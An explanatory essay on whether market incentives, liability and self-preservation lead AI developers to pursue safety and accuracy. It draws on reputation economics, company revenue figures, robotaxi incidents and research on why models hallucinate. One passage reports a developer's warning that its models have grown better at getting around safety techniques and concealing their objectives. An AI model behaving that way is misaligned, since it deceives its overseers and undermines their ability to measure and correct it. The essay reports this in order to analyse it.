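# Commercial Incentives and Self-Preservation as Reasons for AI Developers to Pursue Safety and Accuracy

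## The question, the companies and the terms

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have selfish reasons to make their models safe and accurate. Customers can stop using a product that fails them, courts can make the company pay for damage, and a large enough disaster would ruin the company and its owners along with everyone else. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how cautious these reasons make companies.

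Optimists claim that developers need safe, correct products to survive in the long run, so self-interest will keep them careful. Sceptics answer that the developers' revenue and their models' abilities have grown very fast, with no restraint visible to outsiders. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported both views in September, while AI companies were themselves talking about a slowdown. Critics told Mills that the money behind faster models would always outweigh safety. Others pointed to the civil or criminal liability that companies with unsafe products face. Mills also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, an investment that developers can profit from only by outpacing their competitors.

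Both claims could be true. A company can grow quickly now and be harmed by its carelessness later, and "in the long run" could mean any number of years. Restraint can also be hard to see, because a developer that delays a model or spends heavily on testing may still grow, only less than it could have. Companies may even have reasons to hide their restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the AI company Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus for investors, in order to sound like a normal business.

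### The companies and their income

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which created the market with its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; and Anthropic, which sells a family of models called Claude. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 to focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register its shares for sale, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

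These companies earn money from business and private subscriptions, from other companies' software that uses their models and, more recently, from advertisers. Anthropic's biggest customers are other companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. About 250 of them had brought in more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some business customers sign fixed-rate contracts. Others connect their own software to a model and pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, and inter.capital ranks this metered use as Anthropic's largest source of revenue. The coding tool Cursor, an early and important example, charged programmers and paid Anthropic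 for the underlying model. The Information described Cursor as trying hard to end its dependence on that model to improve its own margins.

Private users pay a monthly fee, $20 for the basic paid version of Claude. OpenAI also earns money from advertising, which it began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported annualised sales of $1 billion by the end of August, meaning the total if recent sales continued for a year. In early December OpenAI's finance chief put the figure at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questioned whether a pace measured after the Cyber Monday sales would last. That pace is about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. The company plans for much more. The Information reported projections of $102 billion from advertising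 in 2030, out of $284 billion in total, but doubted that anyone could take such a distant forecast seriously.

Who pays for a model, and how, affects which mistakes lose the developer money. If a model invents a software function, a programmer who uses it sees the program fail within seconds, and enough such failures are a reason to switch to another model. If the model invents a clause in a contract summary, the company that relied on it may find out a year later in a lawsuit, or never connect the loss with the model. A private subscriber with a question about medieval history will probably not check the answer. Where advertisers pay, readers have no subscription to cancel, and the developer loses income only if readers drift away or advertisers object. Under metered pricing, the customer pays for a wrong answer at the same rate as for a right one, and then pays again for the second attempt.

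Business customers can track whether AI saves them money. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and in the results Axios cited, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A buyer who measures savings will notice some failures that a casual user would miss, but has no particular reason to measure harm to anyone else.

### How fast they have grown

Most published growth figures for these companies are run rates. Willison (2026) explains that a run rate is usually the most recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the base period can also be a quarter or even a single day. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation. Run rates from two companies are therefore only roughly comparable, and neither is the same as a year's revenue.

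Even with that allowance, the growth beat nearly every forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitics, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Capabilities also exceeded predictions. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Todd may have guessed too high only on revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier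 developers by the end of the year.

According to company announcements that Willison collected, Anthropic's revenue run rate was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion by early April and $47 billion in May. For comparison, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years.

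A filing with the US securities regulator gives firmer, though unaudited, numbers. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year before (Rijo, citing the filing). Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to spending $5 billion on short-term compute (the chips and data centres that run models), along with a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

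Anthropic has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. These commitments are almost all for compute and infrastructure and are spread over roughly two decades. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so most of the money has to come from future customers or investors. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts*, judged that the company looks able to become reliably profitable, but that its filing leaves open whether it can grow fast enough to pay for all this compute. The timing of new releases also matters a great deal, because Azhar found that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old.

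The share offering followed in November. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, the figure most news reports used. The banks then took up their option on further shares. Anthropic (2026) reported two days later that the final sale came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The offering was the largest initial public offering on record. Reports differ on the company's value after the first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used a closing price of about $97, so they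 must have counted different numbers of shares.

OpenAI did worse that autumn. Its run rate ended November at about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cited. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Revenue had still grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put the latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI slowed down out of caution.

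Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reported. The threshold is part of Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for different model capabilities.

### Harm, accuracy and survival

Safety means keeping a model from causing harm, and a developer's incentives depend heavily on who is harmed. If a company lets an AI agent tidy up its billing system and the agent deletes a month of invoices, the company is the developer's customer, so it knows whom to blame for its loss and can cancel the contract. When a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages in a bank's name and empties a pensioner's account, the fraudster is the customer and received the service he paid for. The pensioner is an outsider with no contract to cancel. A model could also help someone build an engineered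 virus that spreads around the world, which would harm everyone, including the developer's staff and shareholders.

Economists call the pensioner's loss an externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not part of it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the laundry, so they have no financial reason to want a filter until a law, a lawsuit or public anger creates that reason. A worldwide disaster is also largely an externality, even though the developer bears part of the loss. If it cost the world $10 trillion, including $1 trillion of the developer's value, nine tenths of the damage would fall on other people.

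Accuracy, or veracity, also covers two separate things. One is the correctness of what a model says and the other is the correctness of its training data, and neither guarantees the other. A model trained on accurate biographies of two chemists with the same surname can still merge them into one fictitious person. This is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Conversely, a model trained on many flat-earth websites can still give the right shape of the planet, because its training data also included rebuttals. Correct data can also become outdated. Advice on a drug dose may have been right when a doctor wrote it and dangerous ten years later. Customers see only the outputs, which a developer can improve without correcting any training data. For example, it can have the model give grounded answers, which rest on a source or other evidence that the reader can check.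 It can also train the model in abstention, which means declining to answer when it is not confident enough.

Caution usually costs money now and pays off later, so a company's incentive to be cautious also depends on how much it values future profit. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one dollar of next period's profit. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a profit of $100 ten years away is worth about $60 now. If the company also faces a one-in-five chance each year of permanently losing its market, the factor falls to 0.76 (0.95 times 0.8), and the same $100 is worth about $6. A rational company in that position would give up very little today to protect its reputation in the 2030s. The discount factor also helps determine whether the prospect of repeat business can keep a seller honest.

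Self-preservation reasoning is the argument that a company or its leaders will avoid causing a ruin they would share. The distinction between the two matters because a company and the people who run it can have different fates. A company can go bankrupt while its former chief executive stays rich, because shareholders can usually lose only what they invested. They can also sell early. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares for just under $2 billion, and that money no longer depends on how Anthropic fares. A board can also dismiss a reckless leader, and the company can carry on without him. An executive who would never knowingly risk her own life might therefore still risk bankrupting the company. The two fates coincide only in a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, and selling shares protects no one from that.

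## How repeat business can make safety profitable

Most AI model failures fall far short of a worldwide disaster. The developer survives them but could lose future sales. Economists studied this kind of incentive before AI was sold, using hamburgers and washing machines as examples. A seller may deliver what it promised because it hopes to sell to the same people again, even when it could save money by making the product worse, buyers cannot check the product before paying, and a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover.

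For frontier developers, the argument needs four premises:

1. Customers notice when a model fails them.
2. They trace the failure to the company that made the model.
3. They can take their business elsewhere.
4. The business they take away is worth more than the money the company saved by being careless.

If all four conditions hold, a company that cares only about profit will still be careful. The argument mainly covers harm to customers. It applies to outsiders only where customers care about them or where the same fault harms both groups.

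### From a failure to a lost customer

Customers often cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They wrote that buyers of complex AI models face a difficulty similar to that of consumers, who cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait and count the failures, but they would then learn about each danger only after it had harmed them, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

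However, a few well-placed customers can catch errors that also affect the rest. A bank that runs 50,000 letters a month through a model will find a 1% error rate by checking a modest sample, and it can then complain, tell others or drop the model. Such checks work for common failures but are much less likely to catch rare ones. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million uses and costs $50 million each time. It costs customers an average of $5 per use, possibly more than they pay for the answer, but almost none of them will ever encounter it.

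A customer who does notice a failure may blame the wrong company. An insurer's clerk, for example, may use a claims program whose maker rents a model from one developer this month and from another the next. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, pointed out that when buyers cannot identify the maker of a bad product, every firm in the industry loses some future sales. If five developers of equal size shared the blame for a failure equally, the careless one would bear a fifth of the loss. Anthropic expects some sharing of this kind, and told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

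Software companies that rent models can keep logs, though, and look up which model wrote which letter. Shared blame also gives developers a reason to watch one another. OpenAI recounted in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that the nuclear industry created and funded a private regulator after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The regulator evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry, which gives companies protection that none could have secured alone.

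Switching developers can be expensive, so a business that has trained its staff on one model and rewritten its software around it will tolerate many problems before it leaves. Switching is also pointless if the other developers are just as careless. But many of Anthropic's customers are billed by use and can cut their spending immediately, without waiting for a contract to end. Metered use brought in about $3.8 billion, or 83%, of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus.

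There is some evidence that customers in this market punish a weak product within months. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a run of unpopular models (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), partly to an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra, and partly to worries about how long Anthropic kept the data that customers sent to its Fable model. But if Mowshowitz is right, customers mostly punished Anthropic for models that were less useful than the competition, and a developer could conclude that it should have moved faster.

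### What a reputation has to be worth

Even if customers notice, trace the fault and leave, a company may decide that the saving was worth it. Klein and Leffler worked out when it would, assuming that only the loss of customers restrains the company. In their model, no court enforces the company's promise, and its managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers freely tell each other everything, so a company that cheats one buyer loses them all.

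A simplified version of their condition needs only four quantities. Suppose that a company earns a profit *m* each period for as long as its customers trust it. By skimping on quality, for instance by testing a model less, it can gain *g*, once. With probability *q* the customers find out and never come back. The first profit the company would then lose lies one period ahead, so it is worth *d* × *m* today, where *d* is the discount factor. The profit after that is worth *d*² × *m*, and the whole endless series adds up to *d* × *m* / (1 − *d*). Since customers find out only with probability *q*, the company stays careful as long as

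*g* ≤ *q* × *d* × *m* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future profits are worth $90 million today. If a shortcut in testing has an even chance of being discovered by customers, who would then leave, the expected loss is $45 million, or four and a half years of profit. The company would turn down any shortcut that saves less than that, and few save that much.

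If there is also a 30% chance each year that a rival takes the company's market regardless of how the company behaved, the discount factor falls to 0.63 (0.9 times 0.7) and the limit falls to about $8.5 million. The company would then accept a shortcut that saves one year's profit.

Klein and Leffler's main finding was that customers must pay more than a product costs to make if they want better than the minimum quality. In a perfectly competitive market the price just covers the cost, so the profit in the formula, *m*, is zero, and the limit is zero too. Such a company has no future profit to lose and will always cheat, even when every customer is certain to hear about it. Customers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay for quality and get the minimum.

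Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that the price has to exceed the cost of the good product by *r* × (cost of the good product − cost of the worst product allowed), where *r* is the interest rate per period. The formula already appears in the working paper behind that article, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. If a thorough answer costs a developer $10 to produce and the worst answer it could get away with costs $6, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an interest rate of about 11% and a price of $10.44. With the added risk that a rival takes over, the rate rises to about 59% and the price to $12.35. If competition pushes the price below that, the developer does better by "milking" its reputation, as Shapiro put it, which here means selling the $6 answer at the price of the good one until customers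 catch on.

Shapiro also showed that slow or unreliable detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If customers have only an even chance of noticing the true quality in any period, the premium doubles. He gave safety features as an example of an attribute that buyers struggle to detect even after the purchase. Delay also lowers the limit in the simplified condition. If customers start leaving five years after the shortcut instead of one, the limit falls from $45 million to about $30 million in the calm market, and from $8.5 million to $1.3 million in the market where rivals may take over.

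Repeat business gives sellers a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes when customers buy often, as AI customers do. A homeowner buys a washing machine every ten years or so, while a company on a metered AI plan buys thousands of answers a day and can stop at any time. For mistakes that show up at once, such as code that does not run, this incentive should be about as strong for AI developers as for any seller. It is much weaker for faults that take years to surface.

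A legal minimum standard for quality would make reputation more effective. In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum leaves a company less to gain from cutting quality while trading on its good name, so buyers pay a smaller premium for honest quality. If the worst permitted answer cost $8 to produce instead of $6, the premium in the example would halve. The drawback is that buyers who were content with the $6 answer could no longer get it. An earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), showed that reputation alone can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all settle on lower quality than fully informed buyers would have obtained.

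Klein and Leffler saw a further safeguard in spending that a company cannot recover. A firm that has invested heavily in its brand loses that investment if customers desert it, so the spending serves as a kind of bond. Anthropic's enormous compute commitments serve the same purpose only to the extent that the company could not recover the money elsewhere. Ortutay reported that compute is expensive and in high demand, so if customers deserted only Anthropic, rivals might well take over much of its capacity. If a scandal hurt demand for AI in general, nobody would want that capacity. The commitments therefore expose Anthropic much more to an industry-wide collapse, which it has limited power to prevent, than to damage to its own reputation.

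### When growth makes a company careful

In the model, the fast growth that sceptics cite as their main evidence is a reason for caution, because it gives a company more future profit to lose. If profits grow by 30% a year at the company with a 30% yearly risk that a rival takes over, next year's profit is $13 million instead of $10 million, the following year's is $16.9 million, and so on. Each year multiplies the value by 1.3 and by 0.63, so 0.819 replaces *d*, and the limit rises from $8.5 million to about $22.6 million.

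No company grows by 30% a year forever. If growth stops after five years and profits then stay level, the limit is about $17.4 million, still double the limit without growth. On this reasoning, a company expecting a tenfold increase in profit ought to protect its reputation more carefully than one in decline, so an observer cannot conclude from the revenue figures alone that the developers have been careless.

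A company has more reason for caution when its growth comes from existing customers buying more than when it comes from new ones. Klein and Leffler noted that a steady flow of new customers who have not heard about past failures raises the short-run gain from cheating. Anthropic's growth seems to owe a lot to existing customers. The same Chinese report put the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Businesses that have increased their spending that much are watching the product, and losing one of them is expensive.

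This assumes that the company grows at the same rate whether it is careful or not. If growth depends on releasing the next model before a rival does, testing slows growth, and the result can reverse. Suppose that a careful company's profits grow 10% a year and a careless company's grow 30%. With the same risk that a rival takes over, the careful company's future profits are worth about $22.6 million. The careless company's are worth about $45.2 million if customers never find out, but an even chance that they find out and all leave halves that to $22.6 million. The two strategies are then worth the same, before counting any money that the careless company saved on testing. The comparison also favors the careful company, because a company that grows more slowly is presumably more likely to lose its market.

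Anthropic appears to see its own position in roughly this way. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", and it claims that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not. *When AI builds itself*, an article by Anthropic, explains that closing the loop means AI agents build and train the next models themselves. As a measure of the company's progress so far, the article reports that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

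Automated research also threatens caution because it can make it harder for a developer to tell how safe its models are. Anthropic told investors that it might improve its models faster than it can develop and check safeguards for them, and that it had in the past failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research when they happened, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing. The models also do a growing part of the company's safety research. Some have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well they behave may decline as a result, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In the reputation models, the seller knows the quality of what it sells, but a developer that cannot tell whether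 it is cutting quality will not respond to the penalty for doing so.

A prospectus may overstate a company's concerns, because companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders cannot later complain. IT之家 also noted that sceptics would call the talk of self-improving models advertising. Anthropic told investors that it does not intend to let Claude design and refine frontier models without effective human supervision, and that it was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to guarantee that people stay in control of development. Such a guarantee would be a real sacrifice if rivals did not make it too. Still, a company that believes it must automate its research or lose has told its shareholders that it considers losing to rivals the more pressing danger.

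### Those who expect the market to help

OpenAI made the optimistic case in 2019, when it wrote that making products that pose no risk to society is generally in a company's economic interest, since people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, expressed the same idea in the title *If your model is going to sell, it has to be safe*.

Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do, and alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Aschenbrenner argued that because society cares a great deal about safety, a developer's ability to align its most powerful model could limit whether it can deploy that model. A company that has solved alignment can sell its model while its competitors wait for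 permission. This argument avoids some of the objections to the argument about brakes, because it doesn't require individual customers to recognise a safe model, as long as governments and the public can delay an unsafe one.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI spreads through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and airlines, for example, do not adopt a tool as soon as it is released. If they are right, a developer that wants those customers has to make its models reliable first, and its income depends more on how quickly buyers come to trust it than on how quickly research advances. The past year's growth is evidence against slow adoption in general, though much of the early growth was in programming, where people find mistakes quickly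 and can usually undo them.

The comparison with brakes is limited because anyone can test brakes in a car park, but customers may not be able to tell whether an AI system is safe. OpenAI described this problem itself in the same 2019 article. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company sells AI software for drones with a popular feature that explains the software's decisions. The company knows the explanations are misleading, but their real purpose is to reassure. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, and the feature keeps selling until something goes badly wrong. Customers can reward only the good behaviour they see, and they may even prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest refusal. It also costs a developer less to improve how a model comes across than how it behaves.

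A developer's principles may also drive customers away. Ortutay reported that Anthropic has courted businesses by stressing safety, but Nolan reported that the company warned investors that its dispute with the US Department of War over military uses could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

OpenAI's article summarised the paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were more doubtful than the line about brakes suggests. They concluded that AI companies, like other companies, have market, liability and regulatory incentives to be responsible, but that these appear to be weaker than in other industries. Buyers know too little about safety. The companies may not know much more, and an overconfident developer will underinvest in safety without meaning to. Many of the harms also fall on outsiders. The paper's example is the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake part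 that could lengthen stopping distances, which put pedestrians at risk as well as the drivers who had paid for the cars.

Their last reason concerns speed. If one system could jump years ahead of everything before it, most of its value to the company would come from the advantage over competitors, whatever customers thought of it. Even steady progress could be too fast for the market to respond. Competition might then be more like a single round than a repeated game, and repeat business can influence a company's behavior only if there are further rounds.

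Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, do not race to sell unsafe drugs. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure together make these companies pay for safety failures. Those incentives are strong because people built them over time. Askell and colleagues did not believe that AI companies care only about money. They treated pure profit-seeking as a worst case, since other motives, such as the wish not to hurt anyone, will rarely discourage caution. They limited their pessimism to markets where being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledged that latecomers often do better.

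### What happened after some failures

Stock prices may show whether carelessness costs a company money, though the best-known case is hard to interpret. In February 2023 a Google advertisement showed the company's new chatbot, Bard, making a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have sold because of the error, but they may equally have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. The shares recovered within months.

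There are better statistics on older industries. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that when carmakers recalled cars in the United States, those with better reputations suffered more in the market. If AI buyers behave like car buyers, a developer that advertises its safety has more to lose from an incident than one that makes no such claim. That gives it a stronger reason to be careful, and perhaps also to keep quiet about failures.

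Driverless cars are the closest thing AI has to a real test of the viability argument, and Cruise is the optimists' favourite example. Cruise belonged to General Motors and competed with Waymo, Google's sister company, in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and its chief executive resigned. At the end of 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion in it.

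Carelessness therefore destroyed the business, much as the argument predicts. But Cruise had all of those reasons for caution in advance, and they did not protect the pedestrian. The pedestrian was not a customer, and the state, rather than customers, stopped the cars. If Cruise had not needed a permit, it might have apologised, corrected the software and carried on. The case supports Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, in which society decides who may deploy, better than it supports the version about brakes.

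Waymo shows that a careful company can grow. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By then it was giving more than half a million rides a week. But on 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. A regulator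 could suspend only the part of the service that had gone wrong, which makes a moderate penalty possible and therefore likely.

Repeat business gives developers of general-purpose models a much weaker incentive for safety than it gives driverless taxi companies. A taxi crash is visible and easy to trace to the company, and anyone can compare injuries per mile with those of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable count of bad advice per conversation. The interests of customers and outsiders are also more closely aligned on the road, where brakes protect both passengers and pedestrians. A chatbot that refuses to write letters for a fraudster protects the people he would have cheated, but its developer may lose the fraudster's subscription.

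## Whether customers pay for correct answers

The need for repeat business gives developers a stronger reason to pursue accuracy than to protect outsiders, because a wrong answer usually harms the customer who asked the question. But this incentive depends on customers noticing errors and caring enough to pay for fewer of them, as some businesses do. Many people who use chatbots for advice or entertainment also reward answers that are long, well formatted or agreeable, sometimes at the expense of correctness, and developers have trained their models partly on those users' preferences.

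### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The team, mostly OpenAI researchers, attributed such errors partly to the statistics of training and partly to how the industry grades models.

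Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, until the probabilities it gives to sentences roughly match how often such sentences occur. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a rule. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the text, so the model gets it right. If someone's birthday appeared only once, in an obituary, or not at all, the model may have learned only what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and it fills in a plausible date.

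To prove that this must happen, Kalai and colleagues compared writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile, by accepting each statement to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. They showed that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *v* − *δ*.

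The term *v* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays because each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. *δ* measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

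For facts without any pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that occur only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. These bounds hold even if the training text contains no errors, and errors in the text would raise the error rate. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory counted whatever the documents contained as fact, so a model that repeated a false document did not hallucinate in that sense.

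Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Developers also train their models further before selling them, and could use that stage to teach abstention. Kalai and colleagues blamed the industry's tests for discouraging it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which scores answers from 1 to 10, might rate "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts. On such tests, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. They argued that adding a few separate tests for hallucination would not change much as long as the tests that dominate the leaderboards reward guessing.

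### What a wrong answer costs the customer

Their remedy was to change the grading. Each question would state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points by answering. This is more than zero when *p* × (1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *t*. Multiplied out, that is *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which leaves *p* > *t*. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, at 0.75 it loses 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and at 0.9 it loses 9. A threshold of zero gives the ordinary exam, in which bluffing costs nothing.

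If a right answer is worth *b* dollars to a customer and a wrong one costs the customer *c* dollars, an answer is worth having only when the chance that it is right exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 80 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 20 correctly. If it guesses on all 20, it gets 6 right and 14 wrong on average. If a right answer is worth *b* to a customer and a wrong one does *c* worth of harm, the guesses are worth 6*b* − 14*c*, so the customer wants them only if *c* is less than about 43% of *b*.

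A right answer might be worth 10 cents to someone settling an argument in a pub, and a wrong one might cost them a cent. A right answer might save a law firm $50 of a junior lawyer's time, while a false one that reaches a court might cost the firm $5,000 in apologies, repeated work and lost clients.

| 100 questions | Model guesses | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, unanswered | 86, 14, 0 | 80, 0, 20 |
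| Score on an ordinary test | 86 | 80 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 1 point | 72 | 80 |
| Value to the casual user | $8.46 | $8.00 |
| Value to the law firm, without checks | −$65,700 | $4,000 |
| Value to the law firm, checking every answer at $20 | $2,300 | $2,400 |

The ordinary test ranks the two models in the same order as the casual user does. The casual user accepts any answer with at least about a 9% chance of being correct, so a guess with a 30% chance is welcome. The law firm requires 99%.

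A sensible firm would check the answers before using them, and the last row of the table assumes its checks catch every error. The abstaining model is then worth only $100 more than the guessing one, or a dollar per question, because the firm pays for nearly as many checks. If the firm trusted the abstaining model enough to stop checking, it would gain $4,000, compared with $2,300 from the guessing model with checks, so it would pay up to $17 more per question for the abstaining model. The developer therefore gets most of the reward for accuracy only when customers can rely on the answers without checking them. At these prices, dropping its checks saves the firm money only if fewer than one answer in 250 is wrong. A developer that reduces errors from one in ten to one in fifty has made a much better product, but the firm still has to check every answer.

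### How often current models are wrong

The testing company Artificial Analysis grades models on factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, and subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. "I don't know" counts as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%, so when it did not know the full answer, it was still wrong more often than it held back.

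Progress has still been fast. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, 67% for accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies that 24% of its answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers has since halved, even though the new version of the test dropped the questions that had become too easy.

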